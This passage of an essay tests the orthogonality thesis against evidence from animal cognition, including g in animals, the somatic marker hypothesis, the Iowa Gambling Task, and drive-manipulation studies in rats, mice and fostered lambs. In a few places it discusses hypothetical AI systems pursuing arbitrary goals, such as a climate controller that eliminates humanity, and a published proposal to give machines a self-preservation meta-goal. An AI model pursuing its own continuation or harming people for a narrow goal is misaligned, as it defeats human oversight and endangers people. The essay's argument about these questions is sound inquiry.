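François Chollet, who created the machine-learning library Keras, made a similar claim in a 2017 essay against the idea of an intelligence explosion. He wrote that an octopus's intelligence is specialised in being an octopus and a human's in being human. A human brain placed in an octopus's body at the bottom of the sea would probably not survive for long. Chollet also thought that a mathematical result, the no-free-lunch theorem, had settled the matter. According to the theorem, no problem-solving method does better than chance on average across all possible problems, weighted equally.

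The theorem is true, and a simple case shows why. Suppose you see one flip of a coin and have to predict the next. The possible pairs of flips are HH, HT, TH and TT. The method "expect the same again" is right for HH and TT, and "expect the opposite" is right for HT and TH. If all four pairs are equally likely, both methods are right half the time, and so is every other method. More experience doesn't help, because if all longer sequences are equally likely too, a thousand heads in a row are as likely to be followed by a tail as by another head.

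But a real coin's properties stay the same from one flip to the next. Suppose the coin may be biased, and its chance of landing heads, θ, could be anything from 0 to 1 with equal probability. The chance of two heads is then the average of θ², which is 1/3. The chance of two tails is also 1/3, and HT and TH have a chance of 1/6 each. "Expect the same again" is now right two times out of three, and "expect the opposite" only one time in three. The theorem no longer applies because some problems are now more likely than others.

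Yudkowsky made this reply at greater length in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), using Laplace's rule of succession. After *M* heads and *N* tails, the rule gives the next flip a chance of (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2) of being heads. After four heads and no tails, that is 5/6. A method that always gives heads a 73% chance is ideal for a coin with exactly that bias and poor for most others, whereas Laplace's rule learns the bias of any coin within a few hundred flips. If a coin kept repeating the pattern HTT, the rule would settle on a one-in-three chance of heads, while a person would notice the pattern and predict every flip.

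One method can be more general than another in a world with regularities, even though none is best for every conceivable world. Yudkowsky points out that people have walked on the Moon and octopuses haven't. He grants that the parts of the human brain that control movement might never learn to work eight arms directly. But he expects that people could learn to steer an octopus-like robot from a console, as they learn to drive cars and fly aeroplanes.

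A weaker form of Chollet's broader point still holds. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, a February 2026 paper, calls human generality an illusion and says that people are good only at the tasks that matter to their existence. But it grants that people can quickly learn a wide range of things. The orthogonality thesis needs little more generality than that, because it is about skill across varied situations, not every conceivable one.

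### Do animals have a general ability?

Psychologists have known for a century that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. They summarise the pattern with a single number for each person, called *g*. In the simplest model, a person's score on a task is *g* multiplied by how much that task depends on it, plus a remainder specific to that task. In humans, *g* typically explains about 40% of the variation in scores. Burkart and colleagues reviewed attempts to find something similar in animals.

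| Animals | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 241 mice | 5 learning tasks | One factor explains 38% of the variation |
| 60 mice | 6 maze, detour and memory tasks | No general factor |
| 68 border collies | 6 tasks | A general factor explains 17% |
| 22 cotton-top tamarins | 11 tasks | A general factor |
| 99 chimpanzees | 13 tasks | A general factor, stable over two years in the 86 retested |
| 106 chimpanzees and 105 children | 15 tasks | Two factors in chimpanzees, three in children |
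| 99 apes and monkeys of 7 species | 17 tasks | No general factor |
| 24 groups of primates | 9 kinds of experiment | One factor correctly predicts 85% of the rankings |

The mouse tests are fairly basic. A mouse might learn which smell marks the food, how to get through a maze, or where a platform lies in a pool of water. If five tasks were unrelated, the best single factor would explain only a little over 20% of the variation, so 38% means that the tasks have something in common. They don't have a great deal in common, though, since 38% would imply a correlation of about 0.2 between any two tasks if every pair were equally related.

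Other results make it more likely that *g* in mice has to do with intelligence. Among 26 mice, those with a higher *g* searched a complicated maze more efficiently and were better at working out the meaning of a new object by elimination. Training that exercised working memory raised *g* in another group. A study of 43 mice found that *g* didn't just measure boldness, activity or sharp senses, although mice with a higher *g* explored more. Differences in motivation can also make one animal look cleverer than another, and few studies of primates have controlled for them as carefully as the studies of mice have.

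The results for apes are mixed. In 2007, Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orang-utans and 105 two-year-old children. Some tasks were about the physical world, such as remembering where a reward was or judging which of two amounts was larger. Others were social, such as copying a solution or following someone's gaze. The children did no better than the chimpanzees on the physical tasks, though both did better than the orang-utans. On the social tasks, the children did much better than both ape species.

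If human children had more of a general ability, we would expect them to lead on both sets of tasks. Their advantage was in learning from and understanding other people, which looks like a specialised skill. But its effects are very general, because a child who is good at learning from others can pick up cooking, arithmetic or archery from anyone who knows how. When the team later looked for a single factor, they found none in either species. Since there is overwhelming evidence of *g* in humans, the tests may have been unsuited to finding it, which makes the result weaker evidence against general intelligence in chimpanzees.

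Burkart and colleagues published their review with comments from other researchers, several of whom doubted that *g* is a real ability. Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, argue that it is "a statistical abstraction, not a cognitive trait". Arden and Zietsch (2017) make the same complaint in their title, *An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence*, even though Arden had helped run the border collie study. *“Birdbrains” should not be ignored in studying the evolution of g* (2017) objects instead that the review relies too heavily on mammals despite substantial evidence from birds.

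The sceptics are right that correlated scores don't have to come from one ability. Memory and attention might be separate skills that help each other develop, so that an animal with a small early lead in one ends up ahead in both. Burkart and colleagues discuss a model of this kind. Scores might also correlate because some animals have healthier brains.

The correlations also don't refute Tooby's iron law. Families that spend more on food also tend to spend more on holidays, because richer families spend more on everything. But each family still has to give up some food to afford a longer holiday. Similarly, mice with better brains might do better on every task even if each mental program takes resources from others.

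Burkart and colleagues conclude that animal minds, like human ones, combine special-purpose skills with general ability. Some modules are "primary", meaning that they evolved and develop in much the same way in every member of a species. Others are "secondary", meaning that an animal learned them through effort and repeated them until they became automatic. Chess players who see a good move at a glance are using a secondary module. So are chimpanzees from tool-using communities when they see a stick as a possible tool. Chimpanzees from other communities don't see it that way, though they are genetically much the same. A quick, effortless skill therefore may not have evolved for its present use.

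This seems the most plausible reading of the evidence, though the case for a single general ability in apes is far from secure. People, and to a lesser extent apes and crows, are flexible whether or not they have such an ability, since an animal could solve new problems by combining specialised skills, as Cosmides and Tooby suggest humans do.

### Do special-purpose tools come with motives?

Neither the special-purpose view nor the general-ability view settles where an animal's goals come from. If intelligence is a general ability, something else has to supply them. According to Burkart and colleagues, animals pursue innate goals, such as food that tastes good or a burrow that seems safe, and may add others by copying successful companions. These goals can persist after they stop being useful, as our taste for sugar does. On this view, the ability and the goals have different sources, which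 is close to what a defender of orthogonality would expect.

The case for a link between skills and goals is stronger if intelligence is a set of specialised tools. Male mice often kill pups that aren't theirs. A male's first mating starts a timer in his nervous system that counts the days of a typical pregnancy, and he stops killing several days before any pups of his own could arrive. The timer only switches a motive on and off, and the mouse can't use it to plan anything else. Tooby's example, the fear of falling, is similar because it combines a judgement about height with an urge to act on it.

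Many other tools have no such motive built in. The people who looked for rule-breakers in the volcanic-rock experiment had no stake in what an imaginary tribe wore on its ankles. An insurance investigator uses the same skill for a salary, and a swindler can use it to check that his partners aren't cheating him. The cheater detector is specialised for a kind of problem, finding out who took a benefit without earning it, which comes up when pursuing many different goals.

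People also put evolved abilities to new uses, as Humphrey thought they had in farming and science. Reading must rely on visual and linguistic skills that evolved for other things, since writing is only about five thousand years old. Someone who can read can enjoy a novel, forge a will or study for an exam. The same is true of chess and algebra, which people learn slowly and then perform almost without effort. These skills are useful only to someone with goals, but they can serve almost any goal.

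The psychologist Steven Pinker, whose definition of intelligence Cosmides and Tooby discuss, argues that intelligence means nothing without goals. Otherwise we could call a toadstool brilliant for staying where it is. On this view, an intelligent mind must have some goal, but that goal could be making paperclips.

The argument from modularity against orthogonality has another problem. The more an animal's mind resembles a set of fixed routines, the less relevant it is to the thesis. An ant that can do nothing clever except find its way home, for example, isn't very intelligent in the thesis's sense, so its drives are weak evidence for or against it. The most relevant animals are the flexible ones, which can put their skills to new uses.

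### What modularity would need to establish

Modularity would refute the possibility reading only if it held for every possible mind and every workable set of tools included motives that rule out odd goals. Tooby, one of modularity's strongest advocates, rejects this. He thinks natural selection has tried only a tiny fraction of possible programs, and that engineers could build others whose thinking might be arbitrarily strange. He described the AI systems of 2015 as "Buddhas", able to teach without wanting anything, and warned that it would be insane to give them desires. That warning makes sense only if a system can be intelligent without having desires.

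The cost reading is easier to challenge. Suppose an engineer wants a paperclip maximiser that can buy steel from people, some of whom will try to cheat it. If a mind could detect cheaters only by resenting them, the engineer would have to give the machine resentment too, or put extra effort into a substitute, and the cost reading would be false, at least for machines that have to deal with cheats. The Wason experiments suggest that people can spot cheaters without feeling cheated, but the participants presumably had the ordinary human capacity for resentment, so the experiments don't show whether someone who had never had that capacity would do as well.

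If each new tool came with a new motive, more intelligent species would tend to have more final goals, and the frequency reading would fail for evolved animals. Cosmides and Tooby give some support for this, since they think that human programs for friendship, status and coalitions supply motivations as well as concepts. But people also pick up goals through social learning that natural selection never supplied, such as collecting stamps because an admired uncle did. If both points are right, goals do vary with intelligence, but they become more diverse as well as more numerous, whereas the objection from animals requires them to stay within narrow limits.

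## Can anyone decide well without emotion?

Mitchell argues in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) that nothing in psychology or neuroscience supports the idea that "pure rationality" could exist apart from emotion. She draws on research into embodied cognition, the view that thinking depends on the body as well as the brain and that even abstract ideas build on physical experience, as when we speak of grasping an argument. To her, human intelligence seems to be a single system that includes emotions, desires, a sense of self and common sense, and she doubts that anyone could remove one part and leave the rest working.

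Mitchell directs this at Bostrom and at the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who agrees with Bostrom about orthogonality. Russell imagines a climate-control system that lowers carbon dioxide by eliminating the human population. Mitchell thinks such a machine would lack basic common sense, so it could hardly be superintelligent. But the machine might understand that nobody wanted this, just as a burglar knows that the householder wants to keep her jewellery, and do it anyway because it cares only about carbon dioxide.

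Her point about emotion is harder to answer, though it is more cautious than it first seems. She treats it as an open question how far emotions and goals can be separated from the rest of human thinking. The objection from animals depends on the stronger claim that reason can't work without emotion, and a lack of evidence that it can isn't evidence for that claim. The best-known evidence for the claim comes from people with brain damage.

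### Elliot and the somatic marker hypothesis

The neurologist Antonio Damasio wrote about a patient he called Elliot, who had a brain tumour and lost the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (the part of the frontal lobes above the eye sockets) on both sides. According to *The somatic marker hypothesis*, a critical review by Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence (2006), Elliot did as well as other people, and often better, on laboratory tests of memory, attention, mental flexibility and even social knowledge. But he couldn't plan ahead, and he chose unsuitable friends, business partners and activities. Damasio's team later found that Elliot and patients with similar damage had trouble expressing emotion and having feelings.

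The orthogonality thesis is about skill at finding means to ends, and Elliot lost much of that skill as well as some of his emotions. His case therefore seems to support Mitchell, provided that the loss of emotion caused his bad decisions. If intelligence instead meant doing well on tests, his case would be evidence that intelligence and emotion are separable, because he still did well on them.

Damasio thinks it did, and he explains how with the somatic marker hypothesis ("somatic" means bodily). Suppose you once lost your savings in a restaurant venture, and your heart raced and your stomach tightened. Your ventromedial prefrontal cortex linked this bodily state to that kind of situation. When a friend later offers you a share in his restaurant, the link brings back some of the same state, and you feel uneasy before you have looked at the accounts. That unease is a somatic marker. Damasio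 compares a negative marker to an alarm bell and a positive one to a beacon. Markers let you drop some options immediately and save careful reasoning for the others.

Sometimes the brain predicts how the body would react and responds to that prediction, which is faster than waiting for the body. Damasio calls this the "as-if" loop. *Unconscious knowledge*, a survey of the field, reports that on his account the brain bypasses the body more often than not. A marker can also influence a choice without the person noticing it.

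Someone without markers would have to weigh the costs and benefits of every option. This might work in a simple case, but nobody can list all the consequences of choosing a business partner. The person would either dither endlessly or settle on something that most people would reject at once. Elliot's life fits this description. Mitchell doesn't cite Damasio, but if Damasio is right, markers would explain why human reason depends on emotion.

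### The Iowa Gambling Task

Antoine Bechara, Damasio and their colleagues at the University of Iowa designed a card game to study such decisions in the laboratory. The player gets a loan of $2,000, usually in play money, and chooses cards from four decks, one at a time. Every card wins something, but some also carry a penalty. The game ends after 100 cards, though players don't know this in advance. Chiu and Lin (2007) list the original cards in order in *Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?* The first ten in each deck work out as follows.

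| Deck | Win on every card | Penalties | Total won | Total lost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | $150, $300, $200, $250 and $350 | $1,000 | $1,250 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | $1,250 once | $1,000 | $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | $50 five times | $500 | $250 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | $250 once | $500 | $250 | +$250 |

Players do best by avoiding decks A and B, despite their larger wins. In 1994, Bechara's team compared 44 healthy people with six patients whose damage included the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. The healthy players gradually moved to decks C and D, but the patients kept preferring A and B. Elliot played several times and never learned to avoid them.

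The team later reversed the game, so that the good decks had large immediate penalties but even larger rewards later. Patients did badly in this version too, so they didn't seem to be simply greedy for rewards or indifferent to losses. The team concluded that they had a "myopia for the future".

To look for somatic markers, the researchers measured players' sweating by passing a tiny current through their skin. Sweat makes skin conduct better, and people sweat slightly more when something stirs them. Healthy players and patients both reacted after they won or lost money. Healthy players also began to react in the few seconds before they chose a card, and more strongly before choosing from a bad deck. The patients never developed these anticipatory reactions.

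In a 1997 experiment, researchers interrupted ten healthy players and six patients every ten cards to ask what they thought was going on in the game. Healthy players began to prefer the good decks, and to sweat before choosing from the bad ones, somewhere between cards 10 and 50, before they reported a hunch. On average, they had a hunch about which decks were risky by about card 50 and could explain why by about card 80. About 30% of the healthy players played well without ever working out the explanation, while half of the patients played badly even after working it out.

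If these results hold up, knowing which option is best is neither necessary nor sufficient for choosing it, and choosing well also depends on emotion. But three patients who understood a game and still lost at it are weak evidence. Fernie and Tunney (2013), in *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge*, also point out that the difference in anticipatory sweating between good and bad decks reported in 1997 was never statistically significant.

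### What the players knew

The psychologists Tiago Maia and James McClelland suspected that Bechara's team had underestimated what healthy players knew, because the team had asked only vague questions, such as how players felt about the game. In 2004, they repeated the experiment with more detailed questions. *Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data* describes the new questionnaire, which asked players to rate each deck, give their reasons and estimate how much it won or lost on average. Players who chose well nearly always had a reasonably accurate idea of which decks were better. They reported the best strategy more reliably than they followed it. A second group, who answered the original questions, played the same way, so the detailed questions hadn't taught people how to play.

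This suggested that the sweating might be an effect of knowledge. If you know that deck B can cost you $1,250, you may well feel nervous when you reach for it, but your choice need not depend on that feeling.

Bechara, Damasio and colleagues replied in 2005, in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, that their hypothesis had never depended on players' ignorance. They hold that emotional signals help people reason, whether or not people know the facts or notice the signals. They also asked why, if knowledge causes the sweating, patients who knew which decks were bad didn't sweat before choosing from them.

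That is a fair question, but it can be answered without markers. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex sends signals to brain centres that control bodily reactions and, by a separate route, to the striatum, which helps to select actions. Damage could therefore stop the sweating and impair the choices without either causing the other. Dunn and colleagues also think that the reply moves away from the Iowa group's earlier emphasis on unconscious signals and makes the hypothesis hard to distinguish from other accounts of decision-making.

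Maia and McClelland hadn't measured sweating, but Fernie and Tunney did when they repeated the study with 32 people, mostly postgraduate students. Most players knew enough to choose well after about 40 cards. Before that point, the researchers found no difference in anticipatory sweating between good and bad decks, and players didn't choose significantly more cards from the good decks. Players who never showed this knowledge chose more or less at random throughout.

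One result was more favourable to Damasio. Players who eventually learned which decks were bad had larger skin reactions to penalties from those decks than to penalties from the good ones, even before they knew which were which. Players who never learned didn't show this difference. Perhaps a strong reaction to losing helps people learn from the loss, or perhaps the players who learned were paying more attention.

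It's also unclear what anticipatory sweating measures. In 2002, researchers changed the game so that the good decks had the larger wins and penalties. Players still preferred the good decks but sweated more before choosing from them, which suggests that sweating reflects how much is at stake. Damasio's group answered that a marker can be positive as well as negative. That's consistent with the hypothesis, but if more sweat can mark either a good deck or a bad one, sweat alone can't guide the player's choice. In a separate study of 96 students, only the best third of players sweated more before choosing from bad decks, though the middle third also learned the game.

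### People with less feedback from the body

If bodily signals guide decisions, people whose brains receive fewer of them should decide badly. Dunn and colleagues reviewed several tests of this prediction. Six patients with pure autonomic failure, a disease that destroys the nerves that control reactions such as sweating, played the card game better than healthy people. Patients with a spinal cord injury at the neck, which cuts off feeling from most of the body, did as well as healthy people. Twenty patients with damaged peripheral nerves were mildly impaired, but that result had appeared only in conference abstracts.

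Damasio's supporters can explain the good results. Patients with autonomic failure still get signals from their muscles, and those with spinal injuries still get them from hormones and the face. Both groups could also rely on the as-if loop, but this explanation is weaker for autonomic failure. Brain scans of 15 patients with the disease showed shrinkage in regions that represent the body's state, and the loop presumably needs those regions.

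The as-if loop makes the hypothesis very hard to refute. Dunn and colleagues point out that researchers would have to block both every route from the body to the brain and the brain's own predictions, which seems virtually impossible. The loop also weakens the hypothesis as an argument against orthogonality. If a prediction of how the body would react is enough, the body itself isn't essential to good decisions. The prediction only has to indicate whether an option is likely to turn out well or badly, and a machine without a body could calculate that.

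### Reshuffled decks

The order of the cards may also explain the patients' failures. Deck B has no penalty until the ninth card, so a player who takes its first eight cards gains $800, compared with $400 for the first eight from deck D. The evidence early in the game therefore favors deck B, and the player has to change her mind after the first big loss.

In 2005, Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah reshuffled the decks so that the bad ones no longer had this early advantage. Patients with ventromedial damage then played about as well as healthy people. Their problem in the original game may have been with reversal learning, which means giving up a choice once it stops bringing rewards. Other tests had already shown that many such patients find this difficult. The Iowa group's patients did leave a bad deck after a loss, but they went back to it sooner and more often than healthy players did.

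Bechara and colleagues don't think this counts against them. They argue that a person needs a signal to stop in order to abandon a choice, and they take that signal to be a somatic marker. They add that some patients who pass simpler reversal tests still fail the card game. Even if they are right about the signal, markers would have a smaller role than Damasio first proposed, because people could learn which options are good without markers as long as early experience didn't mislead them. Elliot's difficulties in everyday life may have come partly from trouble giving up options that, like deck B, seem good at first, such as a charming business partner who later proves dishonest.

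A person may also fail the game with their emotions intact. Dunn and colleagues describe a patient, RMB, who had damage to the inner surface of the left frontal lobe and played badly despite reacting normally to emotional pictures. *The Level and Nature of Impairment on the Iowa Gambling Task*, a 2025 meta-analysis of brain injury studies, notes that people with damage outside the ventromedial region also have trouble with the game. Bechara's group agrees, and attributes some of this trouble to poor working memory.

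### Do healthy people play the game well?

Even healthy people may not have the foresight that the game was supposed to reveal. Deck C has five penalties in its first ten cards, but each $50 penalty only cancels the win on the same card, so a player breaks even on those five cards and never loses money. Chiu and Lin suspected that people liked deck C for this reason, whatever it paid in the long run. They changed the wins and penalties so that deck C lost money on five cards in ten, but kept each deck's total the same. Then 48 students played the game twice.

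The students preferred decks B and D, which win nine times in ten, and chose deck C about as rarely as deck A. A deck's long-run result had no significant effect on their choices, even in the second game. They seem to have chosen decks by how often each one won.

Latibeaudiere, Butler and Owens (2025), in *Decision-making and performance in the Iowa Gambling Task*, cite a review in which players chose the risky deck B as often as deck D in 13 of 17 studies. They still treat Damasio's hypothesis as a rival to the view that conscious knowledge guides players, but suggest that knowledge and reasoning may matter more than researchers first thought. They also describe a simple model in which a player stays with a deck after a win and leaves it after a loss. It predicts people's choices better than one well-known model in which players keep updating their expectations of each deck.

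Researchers were still divided in 2025. *The linkage between decision-making and bodily states* says that the somatic marker hypothesis may be the most influential account of how the brain and body interact in emotional decisions. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, published the same year, rejects the hypothesis and calls the evidence against an important role for the body in producing emotion "rather overwhelming". It criticises Damasio's example of a squirrel that sees a cat, feels a jolt in its body and runs. On Damasio's account, the brain has to judge that the cat is dangerous before the body can react. Once it has done so, it could make the squirrel run straight away, so it is hard to see what it gains by waiting for the body's reaction.

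The evidence therefore weighs against the idea that people need bodily signals to decide well. There is much better evidence that damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex impairs some kinds of decision, since laboratories outside Iowa have mostly replicated the patients' poor performance on the original game.

### Machines with something to lose

Damasio has also tried to apply his ideas to machines. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), Kingson Man and Damasio note that AI researchers often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, and they ask whose goals. They propose that an intelligent agent in an unpredictable world should have a "meta-goal of self-preservation". Living things stay alive by regulating conditions such as temperature and blood sugar, a process called homeostasis. Damasio thinks feelings are how we experience this process.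 A machine that had to keep itself in working order might therefore develop something like feelings and use them to judge its own behaviour.

In *Need is All You Need*, Man, Damasio and Neven (2022) tested a simple version of the proposal. They trained a small neural network to recognise pictures of handwritten digits, and let the digits affect its learning rate, which determines how much the network changes after each example. Digits from 5 to 9 could raise the rate, and digits from 0 to 4 could lower it. They describe the network as vulnerable because an unsuitable rate makes it worse at recognising the next digits.

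Every hundred pictures or so, the program decides whether to let a digit change the learning rate. Suppose the rate is 0.005 and the network labels the current picture a 7, which would raise the rate to 0.0055. The program makes two copies of the network, trains one at each rate on the most recent pictures, and checks which copy labels those pictures more accurately. It raises the rate only if the copy trained at the higher rate does better.

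The researchers then made the task unstable by swapping labels. After one swap, every picture of a 0 might carry the label "nine" and every picture of a 9 the label "zero", so the network had to unlearn the old labels. They compared the self-regulating network with one that had a constant learning rate and one whose learning rate drifted at random, running each 20 times.

With no swaps, the constant network was the most accurate, and the self-regulating one was only slightly less accurate up to about ten swaps per pass through the data. At 500 swaps per pass, or one for every hundred pictures, the constant network fell almost to the level of guessing, while the self-regulating one kept improving. When quiet and unstable periods alternated, the self-regulating network raised its learning rate quickly as the swaps began but didn't lower it much afterwards, which may have hurt its accuracy in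 later quiet periods. The results were similar for a second set of pictures, which showed clothing.

Man and colleagues conclude that having "skin in the game" helps a learner adapt, but their design can't separate the benefit of being vulnerable from the benefit of having an adjustable learning rate. The digits determine only whether the program tries a higher or lower rate, and the program tests each change before accepting it. Choosing the direction by coin toss could work just as well. The random network doesn't settle this, because it adopted its changes without testing them. Man and colleagues also didn't compare their network with standard methods that adjust the learning rate automatically, such as Adam, although they doubt that such methods suit a task that keeps changing.

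The vulnerability is also milder than the description suggests. In the published pseudocode, the change in learning rate depends on the label the network predicted, even when that label is wrong. If the network mistakes a 2 for a 7, it gets the effect of a 7, whereas a poisonous mushroom still poisons an animal that mistakes it for an edible one.

Even a successful experiment would have raised a problem for the objection from animals. The network "needs" only a suitable learning rate, which no animal has to seek. If machines did learn better when they had something to lose, engineers could choose what that was. Man and Damasio saw the danger in building machines that care about their own survival, and suggested giving them more feelings so that they could have empathy. That proposal also assumes engineers can decide which feelings a machine has.

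### Ranking options and having feelings

Damasio's work could imply that good decisions require valuation, meaning some process that ranks options as better or worse. It could also imply that they require the particular feelings evolution gave us, such as fear, disgust and affection. Mitchell's argument against Bostrom depends on the second conclusion, but most of the evidence supports only the first.

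An agent that couldn't rank its options would have no reason to choose one over another, and it might do nothing, much as mice that can't make dopamine lose the motivation to eat. An agent would also need a quick way to rank its options, because nobody can follow every option to its end. But a defender of orthogonality can accept both points. A paperclip maximiser ranks its plans by how many paperclips they would produce. Chess programs have no fear of losing, but they have long given each position a rough score and dropped unpromising lines of play early, which is the job Damasio assigns to markers.

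Damasio's account of markers is also compatible with unusual goals, because he holds that people acquire markers by learning which outcomes follow from which situations. Players of the card game react to the prospect of losing money, which people did not evolve to value, and they play much the same whether or not the money is real. A stamp collector's stomach may drop when he sees someone handle a rare stamp with wet fingers, because his history has tied an evolved bodily reaction to seeing a stamp mishandled.

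Studies of brain damage can show how humans make decisions, but not how every possible mind must. A petrol car stops when its fuel pump breaks, but an electric car runs without one. Even in humans, losing some emotion doesn't always make decisions worse. Bechara and colleagues acknowledge that patients without normal emotional reactions decide better than healthy people on certain tasks.

Mitchell could still reply that nobody has studied a person with no emotions at all. Elliot and patients like him had lost only part of their emotional lives, and the Iowa patients' skin still reacted when they won or lost. A person who felt nothing might be unable to decide anything, even with the decks reshuffled. If so, that would count against the cost reading, as would a cheater detector that needed resentment, at least for a paperclip maximiser copied from a human brain. An engineer who didn't start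 from a brain would need a way to rank plans by how many paperclips they would produce, but she would need that anyway to give the machine its goal.

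## Can an animal's drives change while its abilities stay the same?

Elliot lost some of his emotions and some of his judgement in the same injury, so it is hard to tell whether one loss caused the other. Experiments on animals can separate drives from abilities more cleanly. A researcher can change what an animal wants, while changing as little else as possible, and test whether it still knows what it knew. If animals became incompetent whenever their wants changed, we might suspect a constraint linking the two. If they used the same skills to pursue the new want, ability and drive would look separable, at least in that species.

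### Rats that came to want salt

Rats normally find very salty water disgusting. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, used this to teach 12 rats to avoid a metal lever. The lever slid out of the wall with a sound, and then a tube squirted a solution about three times as salty as seawater into the rat's mouth. A lever on the opposite wall was followed by a squirt of sugar water, and a third was followed by nothing. The rats soon learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever and turn away from the salt lever.

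After at least 50 pairings of lever and taste, the researchers injected the rats, which had never been short of salt, with two drugs that produce the signals of a severe salt shortage. The next day, the levers appeared without squirts. The first time the salt lever came out, the rats went up to it, sniffed it and nibbled it, and they pressed it down over ten times as much as on any earlier day. They treated the sugar lever as they always had and still ignored the lever that predicted nothing. After several days with plenty of salt, they lost much of their interest in the salt lever.

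The rats learned nothing new about the lever between avoiding it and nibbling it. They already knew that it signaled salt, and only the appeal of salt had changed.

Robinson and Berridge describe this with a model in which a cue's pull depends on its learned value, *r*, and on a number, κ, that represents the animal's bodily state. If we leave out a term for later events, the pull is *r* + log κ. In the state in which the rat learned, κ is 1 and log κ is 0, so the pull is *r*. Suppose *r* is −2 for the salt lever and a salt shortage raises κ to 20. Then log κ is about 3 and the pull becomes about +1, although *r* is still −2. The shortage must raise κ for salt in particular, since the lever that predicted nothing did not become more attractive.

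But a new drive doesn't immediately put all of an animal's knowledge to use. Robinson and Berridge mention earlier experiments in which salt-starved rats didn't work for salt until they had tasted it while deprived. Apparently, a rat could be drawn to a signal for salt without working out that it should repeat an action that used to produce salt. A single taste could fix this, so the gap was small, but the new drive alone didn't make the rats act sensibly on it.

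Salt may also be a special case. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* describes it as the only known food that can either punish or reward an animal depending on what its body needs. Hunger changes how attractive most foods are, but it doesn't usually make an animal want a food that disgusted it before.

### Mice that worked for food they didn't need

A defender of the objection from animals could say that the rats' real goal in the salt experiment never changed. On this view, a rat always aims to keep its body in balance, so it craves salt when it is short of it, as these rats were.

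This reply works less well for experiments on AgRP neurons, cells in the hypothalamus (a region at the base of the brain that helps control hunger and thirst). These cells become more active when an animal goes without food. In *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2016) used mice with a light-sensitive protein in these neurons, so that a laser could switch the cells on. After the mice had eaten as much as they wanted, the researchers ran the laser for an hour with no food in the chamber, turned it off and then offered food. The mice ate nearly as much as they did after a night without food. Even one minute of stimulation raised the amount they ate from 0.14 to 0.34 grams.

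The team also tested whether the mice would work for food. Seven mice had learned to press a lever for pellets, and each pellet required more presses than the one before. Well-fed mice normally press very little. After an hour of stimulation, they pressed the food lever 223 times on average and a lever that did nothing 28 times. The laser did not have this effect on mice without the light-sensitive protein.

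The mice mostly pressed the lever that worked, so they weren't just agitated. They used a skill they already had to get food their bodies didn't need. In this case, the drive changed without any change in the need it evolved to serve.

Researchers can adjust thirst in a similar way. When Chen and colleagues used a laser to stimulate thirst neurons in mice that had drunk enough, the mice licked a water spout about 508 times, compared with 3 times without stimulation. This worked only while the laser was on. An hour of stimulation before water became available had no effect, whereas the effect of stimulating hunger neurons lasted for tens of minutes. The two drives therefore have separate controls that work differently.

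Hunger probably doesn't depend on AgRP neurons alone. According to *AgRP neuron activity enhances reward-related consummatory behaviors during energy deficit in mice*, destroying these cells in adult mice reduced eating in some experiments, sometimes to nothing, but not in others.

Knowing which lever brings food is also a modest skill. Neither the rats nor the mice took a broad set of tests before and after the change, so these experiments show that the animals kept particular pieces of knowledge, but not that their overall intelligence stayed the same. Still, it would be surprising if an hour of artificial hunger made a mouse much less intelligent but left it able to choose the right lever.

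### Lambs raised by goats

Hunger and salt craving come and go, but some changes in what an animal wants last for years. In *Mothers determine sexual preferences* (1998), Kendrick, Hinton and colleagues had goats foster newborn lambs and sheep foster newborn kids. There were 21 lambs and 18 kids, according to Discover's *Maa-Maa's Boys* (1998).

Neuroscientist Keith Kendrick explained the design in a 2002 lecture, *Is having a good parent more important than having good genes?* The fostered animals always had contact with their own species, and some grew up with a sibling of their own kind. For comparison, the researchers kept normally raised sheep and goats in the same mixed groups. Once sexually mature, the animals chose between tethered males and females of both species. The normally raised animals chose their own species. The fostered males almost always chose their foster mother's species,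 whether or not they had grown up with a sibling of their own kind. Fostered females also shifted toward their foster mother's species, but less strongly.

The researchers then kept the fostered animals in flocks of their own species for three years. By the end, the males' preferences had hardly changed, according to *Sex differences in the influence of mothers on the sociosexual preferences* (2001). The females returned to mating only with their own species within one or two years, though they kept some social interest in the other species.

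Fostered lambs played and groomed more than other lambs, as goats do, and fostered kids did so less than other kids. But the animals' aggression, climbing, browsing and calls stayed typical of their own species, so a ram could behave much like any other ram and still prefer to court goats. Kendrick's team didn't test the animals' learning, so we can't say that their intelligence was the same, but the animals could evidently recognise those they preferred. They showed the same preferences when choosing between photographs of faces.

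The rams count against the claim that intelligence always serves fitness. Sheep and goats rarely produce living young together, so a ram that strongly prefers goats will probably leave fewer descendants. Natural selection never favoured that preference, but it probably favoured the learning process that produced it. A lamb that learns from its mother what a mate should look like will almost always learn to prefer sheep, because its mother is almost always a sheep.

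A defender of the objection could answer that the rams still wanted sex and company, as rams generally do, and that only the target had changed. The males would also mate with their own species if they had no alternative. This reply is reasonable, but it weakens the objection, because quite odd targets are possible if evolution fixes only a broad drive and leaves its target to experience.

Rearing can also affect ability. In the same lecture, Kendrick says that rats whose mothers licked and groomed them a lot grew up less easily stressed and better at learning than rats with less attentive mothers. Pups born to inattentive mothers also learned better if attentive ones raised them. In this case, one change in upbringing altered both fear and ability. But pups born to attentive mothers kept their advantage in learning even when less attentive mothers raised them. If those pups also became more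 easily stressed, their upbringing changed their temperament without changing their ability to learn, but Kendrick takes the findings on stress and learning from separate studies.

### Breeding for tameness

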